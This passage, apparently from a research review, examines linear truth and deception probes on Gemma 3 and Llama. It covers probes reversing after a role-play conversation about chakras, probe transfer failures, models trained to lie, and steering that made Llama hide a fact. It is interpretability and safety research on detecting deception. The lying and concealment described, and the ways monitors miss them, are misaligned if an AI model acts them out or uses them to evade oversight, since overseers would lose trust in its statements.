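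If a probe trained on single statements monitored the chakra conversation, it would tend to pass the false claims and flag the true ones, which is worse than a general loss of accuracy. Testing it on general science questions during the same conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the probe still works on those.

Lampinen and colleagues think the direction follows the role the model is playing. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. It changed much less after science fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request. When they extended the chakra conversation with a turn in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered. On this reading, the probe detects what is true according to the current speaker. Training the probe on single statements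 can't separate this from factual truth, because an ordinary assistant's view and the facts nearly always agree.

The evidence comes from a small number of conversations. The reversal also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The probe reads the vector after the answer, so the main experiments can't show whether the direction influences that answer.

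### Whether the model or the probe has failed

When a probe misses a lie, the model may not represent the truth at that point, or may represent it in a form the probe can't detect. Training a new probe in the setting where the old one failed can help distinguish these cases. If a modest linear probe then works on new examples, the information was there. Ying and colleagues' joint probe and von Klinski and colleagues' new probe both fit this pattern, and the false denials that Llama's layer-20 probe misranked were much easier to rank at layer 40. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites another case in which a form of reinforcement learning made deception probes from other domains less accurate, while probes trained on the same domain kept working. Most of the transfer failures therefore seem to be due to the probes rather than to missing information in the model.

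If a new probe also fails, that doesn't prove the information is absent, and the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model that has only learned to recite a false sentence isn't lying, so a probe that finds no lie in it is correct.

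Retraining the probe wouldn't show which answer the model treats as true in the chakra case. A probe trained only on chakra questions at the end of that conversation could do well by learning the old direction with its sign reversed, so its success would show only that the model still distinguishes the two answers. A better test would be to look for one direction that gives the right labels before and after the conversation, on every topic and in every role. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe is a candidate, but they tested it only on single questions and leave longer conversations to future work.

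Even a reliable probe may detect something that the model doesn't use to produce a lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception didn't go along with success at controlling it. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, steering along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama with the difference between deceptive and honest characters in scenarios where it had a reason to hide a fact. Its average disclosure score, where 1 means that it revealed the fact, fell from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. But the replies also took on the deceptive characters' manner of speaking, so the steering may have caused the concealment by changing the role the model was playing.
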